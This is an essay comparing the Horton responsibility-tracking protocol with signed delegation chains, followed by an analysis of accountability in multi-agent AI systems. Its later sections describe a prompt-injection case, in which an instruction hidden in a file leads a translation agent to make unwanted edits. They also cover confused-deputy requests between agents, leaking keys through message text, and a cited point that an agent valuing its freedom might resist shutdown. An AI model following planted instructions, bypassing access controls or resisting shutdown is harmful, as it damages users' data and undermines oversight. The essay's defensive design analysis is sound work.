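| Aspect | What people must be able to do | With a signed chain | With Horton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Delegate without undue delay | Alice signs a certificate | Carol's stub answers automatically |
| Attenuated | Share part of their access | Alice lists fewer permissions | Alice introduces Bob to a more limited object |
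| Chained | Pass on access they received | Bob signs a certificate for Dave | Bob introduces Dave |
| Composable | Combine access from several sources in one request | Bob sends several chains | Bob sends several proxies |
| Revocable | End access they have delegated | The verifier rejects the certificate | Carol shuts off a stub |
| Accountable | Name a responsible party for each delegation | Alice writes a name in the certificate | Alice supplies Bob's Who |
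| Cross-organisation | Delegate between organisations that do not trust each other | Nobody needs an account with the other organisation | Nobody needs an account with the other organisation |

The full wording for "accountable" is "Each delegator must be able to assign a responsible party for each delegation." This covers only the relationship between a delegator and the person who receives access. It does not require that Carol be able to blame Dave directly, or that Dave be able to blame Carol for bad service. Both systems meet this requirement, so the list cannot show which is better at assigning blame.

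Horton and signed delegation chains do differ in attenuation. In Horton's published code, Alice's `intro` message contains only Bob's Who, and Carol's new stub leads to the same object Alice uses. To let Bob read a page but not edit it, Alice needs a read-only version. If Carol's page can supply one, Alice can introduce Bob to it, and Carol will log his requests as Bob's. Otherwise, Alice must build her own read-only forwarder, and Carol will log Bob's requests as Alice's.

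With a certificate, Alice can remove the edit permission without anyone's help, and Carol can still distinguish Bob's requests from Alice's. But Alice can use only restrictions that Carol's verifier supports, whereas a forwarder can enforce any rule Alice can program.

### "Not needed"

In April 2021, someone on the same mailing list asked how identity works in capability systems that rely on a programming language. Webber, who wrote most of the zcap-ld specification, recommended the Horton paper. Karp (2021) replied that Horton's approach "is not needed when you have certificates or even opaque tokens". He advised against spending much time trying to understand the paper, adding that he could say so because he had co-written it.

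Webber was more cautious. Arguably, zcap-ld attaches an identity automatically, because each certificate identifies the delegate's key, but Webber thought that focusing too much on the delegate could cause its own problems.

Karp's remark is hard to defend for opaque tokens, which are random strings that a server looks up in its own records. Bucci and colleagues explain that Alice can get a separate token for Bob only through some kind of exchange, during which the server can record who Bob is. This exchange is much like a Horton introduction, in which Carol creates a stub with Bob's Who on it.

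A plain token also has the same weakness as the version of Horton without wrapping. If Carol sends Bob's token to Alice to pass on, Alice can keep a copy and use it, and Carol will blame Bob. Carol could prevent this by encrypting the token for Bob or requiring a signature from his key.

### Miller's challenge

In September 2025, Karp made a milder claim, that assigning responsibility is "more direct" with certificates. Miller replied that Horton can run on top of any object-capability system, including one built from certificates, and would still track misbehaviour by callers, providers and introducers. He suspected that using other information in the certificates to assign blame would break Horton's logic. He asked Karp for an example whose outcome differed from Horton's and was "not clearly worse".

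Karp answered with the example of Alice, Bob and Dave. Three days later, Miller wrote that it was certainly close to Horton's logic and might be identical. He had no time to look for differences, so he asked whether anyone else knew of any.

Karp suggested auditability, since his certificates already contain the information needed to deal with a misbehaving caller or provider. Exposing them carries little risk because they are useless without the secret key. Miller asked whether Karp meant non-repudiation, which Horton has only if the underlying system provides it. Miller then narrowed the question to whether Karp's scheme was as secure as Horton running on certificates that support non-repudiation, and did not immediately see a difference. Karp said he would not be surprised if the two were equivalent, but nobody offered a proof or a counterexample.

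### Who answers for Dave's spam

A single misuse can show where signed delegation chains and Horton differ. Carol owns a wiki page, C. She gives Alice access, Alice gives it to Bob, and Bob gives it to Dave, who then fills the page with spam.

Under Karp's rule, Carol blames Alice, Alice blames Bob, and Bob blames Dave. Carol does not need to know anything about Bob or Dave. In Horton, Dave's messages arrive through a stub with his Who on it. Carol still holds Alice responsible unless she has evidence that Dave and Bob are independent people, in which case she can blame Dave without blaming Alice or Bob.

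Karp's rule therefore gives the same result as Horton as long as Carol lacks evidence about the others. Karp's rule suits a company that has a contract with Alice and no interest in her subcontractors. The results differ when Carol already knows Dave, perhaps because he works in her building. Under Karp's rule, she still blames Alice, whose only mistake was trusting Bob.

Both systems let Carol cut off only Dave. With zcaps, her verifier can reject his certificate and still accept Bob's, and Alice and Bob can cut Dave off too. Zagidulin and Caballero explain that anyone whose key appears in a chain can revoke a certificate in it by notifying the server that controls the resource, and that doing so also ends all access that depends on that certificate. This fits Karp's rule well, since Bob can act against the person he must answer for, whereas in Horton he would have to ask Carol. But revoking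 Bob's certificate also cuts off Dave, even if Dave is innocent, until somebody gives him a new certificate. In Horton, Carol can shut off Bob's stub and leave Dave's working.

One-off keys make it harder to suspend someone who has access by more than one route. Suppose Erin has also given Dave access to the page. In Horton, both of Dave's stubs carry the same Who, so Carol can find them and shut them off together. If each certificate uses a different key, she cannot tell that both keys belong to Dave. Dave could also avoid being linked in Horton by using a second Who with Erin, but Carol would then have no evidence that this new party was independent, so she would hold Erin responsible for it.

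### Who makes the key

Blame also depends on who creates Bob's keys. Developers of Tahoe-LAFS, a distributed file-storage system, compared five ways for Alice to delegate to Bob. If Bob makes the key pair and sends Alice the public key, only he has the secret key. If Alice makes the pair and sends Bob both keys with the certificate, she can keep a copy of the secret key and impersonate him.

Bob can protect himself by making a second pair of keys. He uses the secret key Alice gave him once, to sign a certificate for his new public key, and from then on uses only the new pair. A server that records whole chains can then distinguish Bob's requests from any that Alice makes with her copy of the old key.

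Karp's example does not specify who makes the keys. Under his rule, this hardly matters to Carol, because she blames Alice even if Alice spams the page with the key she made for Bob. The May 2007 draft made the same point about framing in Horton. But if Carol learned that Bob was independent and began to blame him directly, Alice could frame him with a key she had made for him. Certificates can therefore support Horton's direct blame only if each person creates their own key or replaces the one they received.

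### Delegating while Carol is offline

Suppose Carol's computer is off overnight. With Horton, Alice cannot introduce Bob until morning, because Carol must create his stub. With zcaps or UCANs, Alice can sign a certificate for Bob that night, and Bob can sign one for Dave an hour later. According to Zagidulin and Caballero, each delegator needs only the recipient's key or identifier, without a connection to any server.

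Dave still cannot edit the page while Carol's computer is off, but he can as soon as it comes back on, even if Alice and Bob are offline by then. If Alice cannot reach Carol but can reach Bob over a local network, she can delegate to him immediately.

Carol gives up some control in exchange. In Horton, she can refuse an introduction, and she can log it even if Bob never uses his access. With certificates, she learns about Dave only when he makes a request. Bob could sign any number of certificates without her knowledge, though she can still reject each one when someone tries to use it.

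Revocation still requires a connection. Zagidulin and Caballero found that in every system they examined, whoever enforces access must either receive notice of a revocation or look it up. If Alice revokes Bob's certificate while she has no connection to Carol, Bob can keep using the page until Carol learns of the revocation or the certificate expires.

Certificates also save messages. Under the assumptions used earlier, Horton needs 4*k* + 1 messages for *k* capabilities. With certificates, two messages are enough for any *k*, because Bob can send Alice all the public keys he needs in one message and she can return all the certificates in another.

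In return, Carol's verifier has more to check the first time Dave uses the page: the signatures on the certificates for Alice, Bob and Dave, as well as the one on his request. Howell and Kotz's *End-to-end authorization* describes a system based on SPKI and reports how long this kind of checking takes. On 270 MHz computers, the server took 190 milliseconds to read and verify a client's proof of authority. Once it had stored the result, mapping a request to that proof and checking the client's authority added only about 5 milliseconds.

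### When the page loses Dave's edits

Suppose Dave behaves well but Carol's page keeps losing his work. In Horton, Dave's proxy carries Carol's Who, so he can blame her and stop using the page. Under Karp's rule, he complains to Bob, Bob complains to Alice, and Alice complains to Carol. This is slower, but it may work better if Carol would ignore a stranger but listen to Alice. It fails if Bob doesn't pass the complaint on.

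Dave could also look at the first key in his chain, which controls the page. If he knew that this key was Carol's, he could blame her directly, much as in Horton.

The chain shows who had the right to run the page, but not what the page did. Zagidulin and Caballero note that neither zcaps nor UCANs include signatures on the server's replies. So a certificate helps Dave work out where to complain, as Karp says, but it does not help him show that the page lost his edits. KYA-OS, a newer system based on zcaps, signs each reply together with the request it answers.

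### What each party learns about the others

Karp's scheme and Horton reveal different things about the people in the chain:

| Party | With a signed chain and one-off keys | With Horton |
|---|---|---|
| Carol | Every link, but perhaps not whom the keys belong to | The Whos of Alice, Bob and Dave |
| Alice | Bob, and Dave only if somebody shows her the later certificate | Bob, and Dave only if somebody tells her |
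| Bob | Alice, Dave and the key that controls the page | The Whos of Alice, Dave and Carol |
| Dave | Every link above him | The Whos of Bob and Carol |

Dave sees more with certificates because he must carry the whole chain. If Alice writes Bob's real name in her certificate, Dave can read it. If the chain uses one-off keys and names such as "contractor 7", he learns little more than how many people came before him. Zagidulin and Caballero consider this enough privacy for most purposes. None of the systems they examined can hide the links themselves from the verifier.

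The same privacy prevents Carol from recognising Dave when he arrives through Erin. Horton's stable Whos help her recognise people, but they also let her follow what each person does across all her objects.

Certificates can also show who is behind a relayed request. Howell and Kotz built a web gateway to an email database. An ordinary gateway makes requests under its own name, as Alice does in Horton when she relays messages for Bob, so the database cannot see who is behind them. Their gateway names the client it is acting for and supplies proof that the client authorised it, so the database can record both the gateway and the client. This works only if the gateway chooses to identify its clients, so it would not expose an Alice who wanted to hide Bob.

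### Evidence for outsiders

If Carol keeps Dave's signed request and the certificates that came with it, anyone with her root public key can check them. She could not have forged Dave's signature. With Horton, an outsider has only her log, which she could have invented.

Miller and colleagues deliberately left out such evidence. They do not explain in the 2007 paper why avoiding non-repudiation is desirable, but they cite work by Aumann and Rabin on deniable authentication, which lets the recipient of a message be sure who sent it but not prove it to anyone else.

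A digital signature gives strong proof of authorship, which some legal systems accept. Borisov, Goldberg and Brewer argue in *Off-the-Record Communication, or, Why Not To Use PGP* that most social communication online should leave no such proof. Their argument applies well to a wiki. Carol needs to know whether to suspend Dave, but she does not need to be able to prove to his employer, years later, what he wrote. If Horton always produced that proof, Dave would have to accept that risk whenever he edited a page. Horton leaves the proof out, and people who want it can run Horton on a system that signs messages.

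A valid signature also doesn't prove that the key's owner chose to sign. The blog Financial Cryptography (2007) quotes the security researchers Ellison and Schneier, who observed that what really happens is "your machine signing for another machine". If malicious software on Dave's computer uses his key, the signature is valid even though Dave did nothing.

Karp's one-off keys weaken the evidence further. Alice's certificate grants access to a key and includes the name "Bob", but Alice wrote that name. If Bob has never used the key for anything else, he can deny in court that it was his. Zagidulin and Caballero describe the party responsible for each link as "non-repudiable", which is true of the key but not necessarily of the person. Bob could link the one-off key to himself by signing it with a permanent key that people already know is his. Anyone who saw that signature could identify him,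 so he would lose some of the privacy that one-off keys provide.

Karp distinguishes non-repudiation from audit. Non-repudiation usually concerns two parties, as when Alice proves to a judge that Bob is responsible for something. In an audit, a third party usually monitors many others, and the audit may not produce such proof. To protect privacy, it might show that two parties interacted without revealing the details.

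An auditor using Horton can compare Carol's log with Dave's and look for entries that do not match, but cannot detect a lie that both tell. With certificates, the auditor does not have to take Carol's word for who granted access to which key, but still has to ask Alice who "Bob" is and Bob who "contractor 7" is. If Bob has lost his records, the trail may end with a key that nobody can identify.

### What would settle the question

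Before anyone can prove that Horton and certificate chains assign the same blame, they need to define "the same". One possible definition uses a party *p*, a history *h* of everything that all the parties did, and the evidence *e* that *p* has about who is independent of whom. Let H(*p*, *h*, *e*) be the party that *p* blames under Horton, and let S(*p*, *h*, *e*) be the party that *p* blames with signed chains. The two are equivalent if

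H(*p*, *h*, *e*) = S(*p*, *h*, *e*)

for every party, history and body of evidence, including histories in which some parties cheat. One case where the results differ is enough to disprove it.

By this definition, Karp's scheme is not equivalent to Horton. If Carol knows that Dave is independent and he posts spam, she can blame Dave under Horton, but Karp's rule has her blame Alice. But this does not meet Miller's challenge, because Horton's result is better for Alice and no worse for Carol, who can still choose to blame Alice.

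A modified scheme comes much closer to assigning the same blame as Horton. Each party would make a long-term key and use it for every certificate, and Carol would keep every chain she received. She could blame anyone in a chain once she had evidence about them. She would then recognise Dave when he came through Erin, and could blame him directly.

A proof that this version always matches Horton would have to show that each new certificate gives Carol and the recipient the same information as a new stub and proxy, whatever the delegator does. It would have to cover the known ways to cheat, such as Alice making a key for Bob or passing off a fake service as Carol's. A model checker like the one Murray used could first search small cases for a counterexample.

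Offline delegation is the best available answer to Miller's challenge. When Alice cannot reach Carol, she can still give Bob access through a certificate chain, and Carol can see which link he used when he makes a request. With Horton, Bob gets no access until Carol is available. Running Horton on top of certificates would not change this, because Alice's proxy would still have to send `intro` to Carol's stub. This difference affects when Alice can delegate, not whom Carol blames afterwards, so the two systems could still assign blame equivalently. To support offline delegation, Horton would need a way to make introductions without Carol, which its inventors left for future work.

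## How Horton would apply to a chain of AI agents

Horton tracks the messages between parties, regardless of how a program came to send them. An AI agent could therefore replace any of the programs in the earlier examples, and the proxies, stubs and gifts would work as before.

Chains of agents that cross company boundaries are still unusual. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) found in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that companies in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to each other on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel. The researchers expect agents to deal increasingly with other companies' agents.

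### One file and three agents

In this hypothetical example, Alice operates a coordinating agent for a firm, Bob operates a contractor's agent that writes summaries, and Dave operates a translation agent. Carol runs a service that stores the firm's records, including a file, C, that is partly in Portuguese.

Alice's agent asks Bob's agent to summarise C and save the summary at the top of the file. Bob's agent reads C and passes it to Dave's agent for help with the Portuguese. Dave's agent reads the file, returns a translation and makes 40 unwanted edits to names and figures in C. Bob's agent then saves its summary.

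As in the earlier examples, Carol makes the stub S3 for Bob and S6 for Dave. If everyone logs messages as tvcutsem's JavaScript version does, the four logs contain these entries:

| Party | Entries | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | She asked Bob to perform "summarise" | 1 |
| Bob | Alice asked him to perform "summarise"; he asked Carol to perform "read"; he asked Dave to perform "translate"; he asked Carol to perform "edit" | 4 |
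| Carol | Alice asked her to accept Bob; Bob asked her to perform "read"; Bob asked her to accept Dave; Dave asked her to perform "read"; Dave asked her to perform "edit" (40 times); Bob asked her to perform "edit" | 45 |
| Dave | Bob asked him to perform "translate"; he asked Carol to perform "read"; he asked Carol to perform "edit" (40 times) | 42 |

Carol shuts off S6, so Dave's agent loses access to the file, but Alice's and Bob's agents keep working. Carol's service saves earlier versions, so she can reverse the 40 edits under Dave's Who and keep the one under Bob's. She should still check the summary, which may repeat a wrong figure from Dave's translation.

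Alice and Bob have no record of the unwanted edits, so they will find out only if they look at the file or Carol tells them.

Dave's agent needed only to read C. Bob could have prevented the edits by introducing Dave to a read-only version of the file, if Carol's service offers one, but Horton does not require him to.

Carol's evidence that Bob and Dave are separate parties matters more with AI agents, because one person can run many of them. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person.

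Christopher Allen's notes, *Miller, Donnelley & Karp (2007) Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, also apply Horton to a coordinating agent and its workers, but they wrongly cast Carol as the coordinator, standing between Alice and Bob and wrapping the access that Bob receives. In the 2007 paper, Carol provides the object. The coordinator corresponds to Alice, who makes the introduction and then drops out of the path. In Allen's version, the coordinator would have to watch the workers to respond to the 40 edits, but in Horton the records service can respond because it has the log and can shut off the stub.

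### The same task with one access key

Many online services give access to anyone who presents the right key, a string of characters. Suppose Carol issues one key to Alice, and Alice's agent sends it with a request to Bob's agent, which sends it with a request to Dave's agent.

Carol's log now contains 43 requests under Alice's key: two reads and 41 edits. One of the edits is the summary, but Carol has to read them to find out which. She can stop Dave only by canceling the key.

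| | With Horton | With one shared key |
|---|---|---|
| Name on the 40 edits | Dave | Alice |
| What Carol shuts off | S6 | Alice's key |
| Who keeps working | Alice and Bob | Nobody, until Carol issues a new key |
| How Carol finds the edits to reverse | By the Who on each edit | By reading all 41 |

Alice will have to give Bob the new key before his agent can continue, and his agent could pass it to Dave's again.

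*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, objects to handing raw keys to subagents because it gives them more access than the task requires. It suggests a "delegation capability token" that attaches restrictions to the key, such as read-only access to one folder. Each agent in the chain can add further restrictions before passing the token on. Such a token could have blocked Dave's edits. But if Bob had legitimately given Dave permission to edit, Carol would also need to know whether Bob or Dave was using it.

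Shared keys seem to be common, although the evidence is weak because it consists of vendors' figures cited second-hand. *delegation without escalation* cites a report by Gravitee in which 45.6% of teams relied on shared credentials when one agent authenticated to another. It also cites an audit by Grantex of 30 popular open-source agent projects, none of which gave each agent its own cryptographic identity or could revoke one agent's access separately.

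### One Who for a run, an agent or an operator

In the example, each operator has one agent and one Who. Suppose instead that Dave has three agents, for translation, transcription and formatting, and is running 20 copies of each. All 60 use Carol's service, and one copy of the translation agent makes the unwanted edits. How much of Dave's work stops when Carol suspends the Who depends on what it stands for:

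| What each Who stands for | Runs that stop | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| One run of an agent | 1 | The other 59 runs, and any new ones |
| One agent | 20 | The transcription and formatting agents |
| The operator | 60 | Nothing of Dave's |

Giving each run of an agent its own Who produces the most precise log, but suspending one copy does not stop the next, as Bucci and colleagues warned about short-lived agents. Because the next copy still needs an introduction, Carol could block it by refusing introductions from Bob, but this would also keep out anyone else he introduces.

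If each agent has its own Who, Carol can stop every copy of the faulty agent without affecting Dave's other services. But it is hard to decide when an agent counts as a new one. If Dave changes the language model or rewrites the instructions, he has a plausible reason to create another Who, and Carol cannot easily check whether he fixed the fault.

A Who for the operator comes closest to Horton's idea of a party, since Dave is the one who can answer for the damage. But Dave has to work out from his own records which of the 60 runs made the edits, and meanwhile the 59 harmless runs have lost access.

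Reid and colleagues want to identify both the run and the person responsible, so they recommend giving each copy of an agent its own identifier and linking each agent to a named owner.

Dave can provide this with Horton's ordinary introductions. Bob introduces Dave under the operator's Who, and Carol makes S6. Whenever a run needs the file, Dave's software uses S6 to introduce that run under its own Who. Carol's log then shows that Dave asked her to accept run 17, followed by what run 17 did.

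If run 17 makes the unwanted edits, Carol can shut off only its stub. If run 18 makes them, she can shut off S6 and, if she has recorded where each stub came from, all the stubs that came from S6. She already has grounds to hold Dave responsible for both runs, because he introduced them and neither is independent of him. Miller and colleagues don't describe this arrangement, but their published code allows it. The arrangement adds four messages for each run that needs a file.

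The software's design may suggest a natural boundary for a Who. serefayar's *OCapN and Structural Authority in Agentic AI* considers running agents on OCapN, a way of passing object-capabilities between machines. Each agent would have its own "vat", an isolated unit with its own objects, and could reach other agents only through capabilities. A Who for each vat would fit this design. The post argues, correctly, that every action would be traceable to a specific capability, but this does not settle whom to blame when two agents share one.

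Operators also need to decide when access ends. In the published code, S3 and S6 keep working after the summary is finished. Reid and colleagues warn about subagents that continue to run after someone has shut down the agent that started them, and suggest time limits. Carol could likewise make each stub expire when its task should be over.

### Keeping the Be object away from the model

Anyone who holds BeDave, Dave's Be object, can act as Dave. His translation agent therefore needs to use it without being able to give it away.

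Reid and colleagues distinguish an agent's language model, which plans and writes text, from its harness, the software that turns this text into actions and returns the results. Dave should keep BeDave in the harness, along with his proxies and stubs. The model could then read C as follows:

1. The harness tells the model that it may use something called "file 1".
2. The model writes a request to read "file 1".
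3. The harness looks up the proxy for C under that name and sends the message.
4. Carol's stub logs the request as Dave's and returns the text.
5. The harness passes the text to the model.

The model never receives the proxy or BeDave. Somebody who tricks it into revealing everything it has seen may learn what is in the file, but cannot act as Dave. The name "file 1" is useless outside his harness.

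kriskowal's *Create Endo AI Agent Capp* describes a similar division in a planned agent for Endo, the JavaScript capability system. A plugin holds the agent's powers, including the ability to request and save capabilities, and passes messages to and from the language model. If the model writes code, the plugin turns it into a request to run the code, which the user can see.

The plan fits a wider argument that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component. According to *The Revocation Horizon*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues made this argument in a May 2026 preprint, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. They analysed 11 real-world attacks and concluded that making models harder to fool was not enough.

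If Dave's agent can run commands on the computer that stores BeDave's secret key, the model may be able to read the key from the disk, so Dave should keep the key on another machine or in a process that the agent cannot inspect. If he rents his agent from a hosting company, that company probably controls the harness and could act as Dave.

Keeping BeDave in the harness also doesn't stop the model from misusing it. The model can request 40 edits, and the harness will send them under Dave's Who unless Dave has added a check, such as a limit on the number of edits or a requirement that a person approve changes to the original text.

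Bob needs his own check on introductions. In the published code, his proxy automatically requests a stub for Dave when Bob's agent passes C as an argument. Bob's model therefore decides who gets access to the file, but Bob may have to answer for the choice. His harness could allow introductions only to approved parties and require his approval for others. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar control, in which "meta-permissions" limit what an agent may grant and an outside verifier reviews the grant if the agent is a poor judge of others.

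### Agent systems that come close

No AI agent system from 2025 or 2026 appears to implement Horton. The closest proposals mostly rely on signatures, so they resemble the delegation chains that Karp prefers.

Two common standards for AI agents leave a gap in access control. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents give each other tasks. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) says that both standardise authentication and broad permissions, but that other mechanisms must tie permission to particular operations. *AIP* (2026), a paper on the Agent Identity Protocol, says that A2A agents declare their own identities. When one agent delegates to another, A2A does not verify the first agent's authority, limit what the second may do or record the delegation.

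A2A also deliberately hides how each agent works. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) notes that this helps companies cooperate but makes it harder to assign liability, so companies need better audit trails than A2A provides. Horton would suit this setting because it records only the messages between parties and does not need to inspect their agents.

The Agent Identity Protocol uses signed tokens that agents can narrow and pass on while offline, and it works across MCP and A2A. An expired internet draft, *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, proposed signed receipts for every step of a chain and every decision on whether to allow an action. Carol could learn from such records that Dave's access came through Bob. But neither system has Carol create a separate stub for each party during the introduction, which is Horton's defining feature.

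*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) draws directly on object-capability theory. Each request carries its full delegation chain, and an agent may do only what everyone in the chain is allowed to do. If Alice and Bob can read and edit the file but Dave can only read it, the result is:

{read, edit} ∩ {read, edit} ∩ {read} = {read}

This blocks Dave's 40 edits. It is also meant to prevent confused deputies, but it can do so only when someone in the chain lacks permission to edit. If all three have permission, the edits go through.

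*Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) takes another approach with Touba, a programming language for agents. In its example, an invoice desk delegates to an invoice clerk. The desk's code must declare that it uses the clerk, and the clerk's code must declare that the desk may call it. In Horton, the receiving side can also refuse, since Carol can reject Bob's introduction. But a programmer writes the relationships in Touba's example in advance, whereas Horton creates new ones while programs run.

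### Instructions hidden in a file

Horton identifies the party that sent a message, but not the text that led an agent to send it. Suppose Erin, another user of Carol's service, had added a sentence to the file telling translators to "correct" the names and figures. Dave's agent mistakes the sentence for an instruction and makes the 40 edits, and Carol's log lists Dave as responsible for all of them. This kind of attack, which hides instructions in material an agent reads, is called prompt injection.

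Suspending Dave is still a sensible first step, because it stops the damage. But if Erin's sentence stays in the file, the next translation agent may obey it too. If several unrelated agents make similar edits soon after reading the same file, Carol should suspect the file.

Carol's log may even help her find Erin. If Erin added the sentence through a stub with her own Who on it, Carol has a record of that edit. She can investigate it, though the record does not prove that the sentence caused Dave's edits. She would have no such record if Dave's agent had picked up the instruction from a public website.

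The instruction might instead have come from Bob's agent, as part of its request for a translation. Dave's log would identify Bob as the sender, but the JavaScript version records only that he asked for "translate". To show that he was following Bob's instructions, Dave has to log the full text of the request. Tomašev and colleagues argue that audits must distinguish malicious instructions from an agent's failure to carry out good ones. An auditor needs the contents of the messages as well as the names to do this.

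Other tools can trace the influence of text more directly. Reid and colleagues describe systems in which a model writes a program instead of handling the data itself. A special interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks it from going anywhere unauthorised. Such a system could complement Horton by recording which material went into an edit, while Carol's log recorded who sent the edit.

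Language models can also bring back the confused deputy problem. Suppose Dave's agent has read-only access to C and asks Bob's agent, in ordinary text, to make the edits. If Bob's agent complies, it uses its own reference to C, and Carol's log records the edits as Bob's responsibility. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially vulnerable to such requests because they tend to trust instructions from other agents.

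Capability rules normally prevent this, because Dave's agent would have to supply the reference used for the edits, and the one it has allows only reading. That protection is lost if Bob's model can read a sentence from Dave's agent and then choose any reference the model holds. Bob could restore the protection by having his harness use only the references that came with Dave's request.

### Keys and links in text

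An agent can bypass Horton by putting a working key or link in the text of a message. If Bob's agent writes a secret link to C in its request to Dave's agent, the message contains no capability for Bob's proxy to replace, and Carol receives no request for an introduction. She will attribute everything Dave's agent does with the link to whoever originally received it.

Reid and colleagues recommend giving agents placeholders for sensitive values and letting a trusted program insert the real values after checking permissions. The harness can treat keys the same way, so that they never enter the model's context and the model can't paste them. This works best if Carol's service rejects shared keys, because otherwise an agent that finds one in an old email can use it instead of its stub.

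Even then, Bob's agent could copy the file's contents into its message. Dave's agent could not edit C, but it could read the copy or send it elsewhere. Carol's log would show only that Bob had read the file.

### Who pays and who can check

*Intelligent AI Delegation* and the Australian report both call for a responsible party behind an agent's actions. The DeepMind paper focuses more on liability between the parties to a contract, while the Australian report focuses on the records investigators would need.

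Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility follow the contracts. Alice has no contract with Dave, so if his edits cost her firm money, she holds Bob liable. Bob can seek compensation from Dave, but he cannot avoid liability by blaming a subcontractor. The rule resembles Karp's rule for certificate chains. It is also compatible with Horton, because Carol can suspend Dave while Alice asks Bob to pay.

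But Bob would be liable for edits that do not appear in his log. Tomašev and colleagues expect him to monitor Dave and send Alice a signed report on Dave's work. With ordinary Horton introductions, Bob would need Dave or Carol to tell him what happened.

He could instead relay Dave's messages through a stub of his own, so that he logs all 40 edits and Carol blames him for them. This corresponds to one form of what Tomašev and colleagues call a "liability firebreak". At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask a human for new authority.

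Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to sign all their messages so that nobody can later deny having sent them. Horton deliberately omits this non-repudiation, but a firm that expects payment disputes would have good reason to add it.

Reid and colleagues separate two questions that investigators must answer: which agent caused an outcome, and who authorised it. Horton helps answer the first by showing that Dave's agent sent the edits. It only partly answers the second, because Carol's log shows who gave Dave access but not whether any person approved the changes. *Agent Accountability*, an internet draft by Mih, Sato and colleagues (2026), similarly distinguishes whether an agent had permission to act from which human authorised the specific action.

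Sometimes no single agent is at fault. Bob's agent might repeatedly ask for more consistent wording, and Dave's might revise the file each time, until 40 reasonable changes have made it unusable. Reid and colleagues say that in such cases investigators can attribute the harm only to the agents as a group. They suggest deciding in advance which people will be accountable for which parts of a system. Carol could see from Horton's logs who took part, but she would still have to decide how to respond.

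For agents from different companies, the Australian report recommends a shared way to verify identities and a shared log that reveals tampering. Each company would sign the records of its own agents' actions. A signature would commit the company to that account, but would not prove that the account was true.

Horton has separate logs and no signatures, so an investigator would have to combine the logs. The same Who for Dave appears in both Bob's and Carol's logs, which makes this easier. But if Bob's agent had given Dave's agent ten translation tasks at once, the entries would not show which task led to the edits. Adding a task number to every message and log entry would fix this if all the companies used it.

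The hardest case for Reid and colleagues is the open internet, where no authority issues identities to all agents and no one can reliably tell everyone that an identity is no longer valid. Horton avoids part of this problem because Carol can shut off Dave's stub without notifying anyone else, but this protects only her own service. Dave's agent can still make the same edits to files held by another company, which will not know about the first 40 edits unless Carol shares her records.

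## The case that AI agents cannot usefully be blamed

Shutting off Dave's access helped Carol deal with the 40 unwanted edits. But Bucci and colleagues doubt that blame is much use when AI agents do the work. They write that the inability to punish an agent "practically eliminates any benefit from responsibility tracking", particularly if the agent is short-lived. Karp edited their draft, so the objection comes from people who want responsibility tracking to work.

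### An agent with nothing to lose

An employee who might lose their job for sharing a password has a reason not to share it. Bucci and colleagues ask whether anyone can fire an AI agent, and whether it would care. A company whose agents kept getting "fired" would try to make them behave better, but Bucci and colleagues think such efforts have had only modest success so far. They expect agents to share credentials more readily than people do, since the threat of punishment barely works even on people.

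An agent may also finish its task and disappear before the system writes its log entry. Because an agent may fail to keep its secrets, the name in the log could be wrong.

Bucci and colleagues compare an agent's identifier to a car's vehicle identification number. If somebody drives into your car, you care much more about who was driving than about their car's number. An agent's identifier might help you stop that agent, but a malicious person can start another one that behaves the same way.

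Bucci and colleagues say that blaming whoever gave the agent its task doesn't seem fair either, because the prompt may be completely innocent. Dave, for example, may have typed only "translate this file". Elsewhere in the draft, they still name the prompter as a possible responsible party, along with the agent's developer and the companies that provide the agent and its model. They don't settle on who should be responsible, though they are sure the agent can't be.

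Karp remarked, in the discussion that Shapiro started, that one can know whom to hold responsible but never who did it. The remark was about people sharing passwords, but it applies even more strongly to agents. Carol cannot tell from her log whether Dave asked for the edits, his agent misunderstood him, or a sentence in the file misled the agent. Horton's Who was meant to identify a party to hold responsible, not to answer that question, so the objection matters only if holding that party responsible achieves nothing.

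### Karp's policy enforcer

Karp has proposed a way to control agents that does not depend on their having identities. His Agent Policy Enforcer would be an ordinary program, with no AI in it, that decides what an agent may do. The enforcer would hold any secrets the agent needs, and the agent would have to ask the enforcer to use them. In the most extreme version, the agent could reach other agents and services only through the enforcer, which could block dangerous requests.

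Suppose Dave's enforcer lets his translation agent read files but not edit them. The enforcer would block the agent's 40 edit requests, and Carol would have nobody to blame because no files would have changed.

This deals with the problem of secrets, much as keeping Dave's Be object in the harness does. Writing the rules is harder. Bucci and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance which permissions an AI agent will need, so the rules have to adapt as it works, and they doubt that a language model can be trusted to adapt them. They suggest conservative rules, with a person deciding the unclear cases, as long as there are few enough that the person keeps reading the requests. The enforcer is still an idea for a prototype.

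Carol would also have no way to inspect Dave's enforcer. If it let harmful edits through, she would still need to know whose it was. She could learn this through Horton, because the enforcer could hold Dave's Be object and send every approved request under his Who.

### The objection in agency law

Agency law governs cases where one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot fill the agent's role in American law. A human broker who cheats a client risks losing income, reputation and perhaps freedom, so self-interest helps keep them loyal. An AI agent has none of these to lose, so liability would not deter it.

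*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about legal penalties and informal ones, such as a damaged reputation. Kolt thinks that building agents to respond to penalties could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Penalties also address the wrong problem when an agent means no harm but lacks competence, as with Dave's agent and its poor Portuguese.

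The companies behind an agent are also difficult to hold liable. One company may train the model, another host it and a third build the software around it, before a user writes the prompt. Cheong and colleagues argue that without internal records, outsiders often can't tell whether harm came from careless testing, a risk a company knowingly took, or a deliberate trade-off to prevent something worse.

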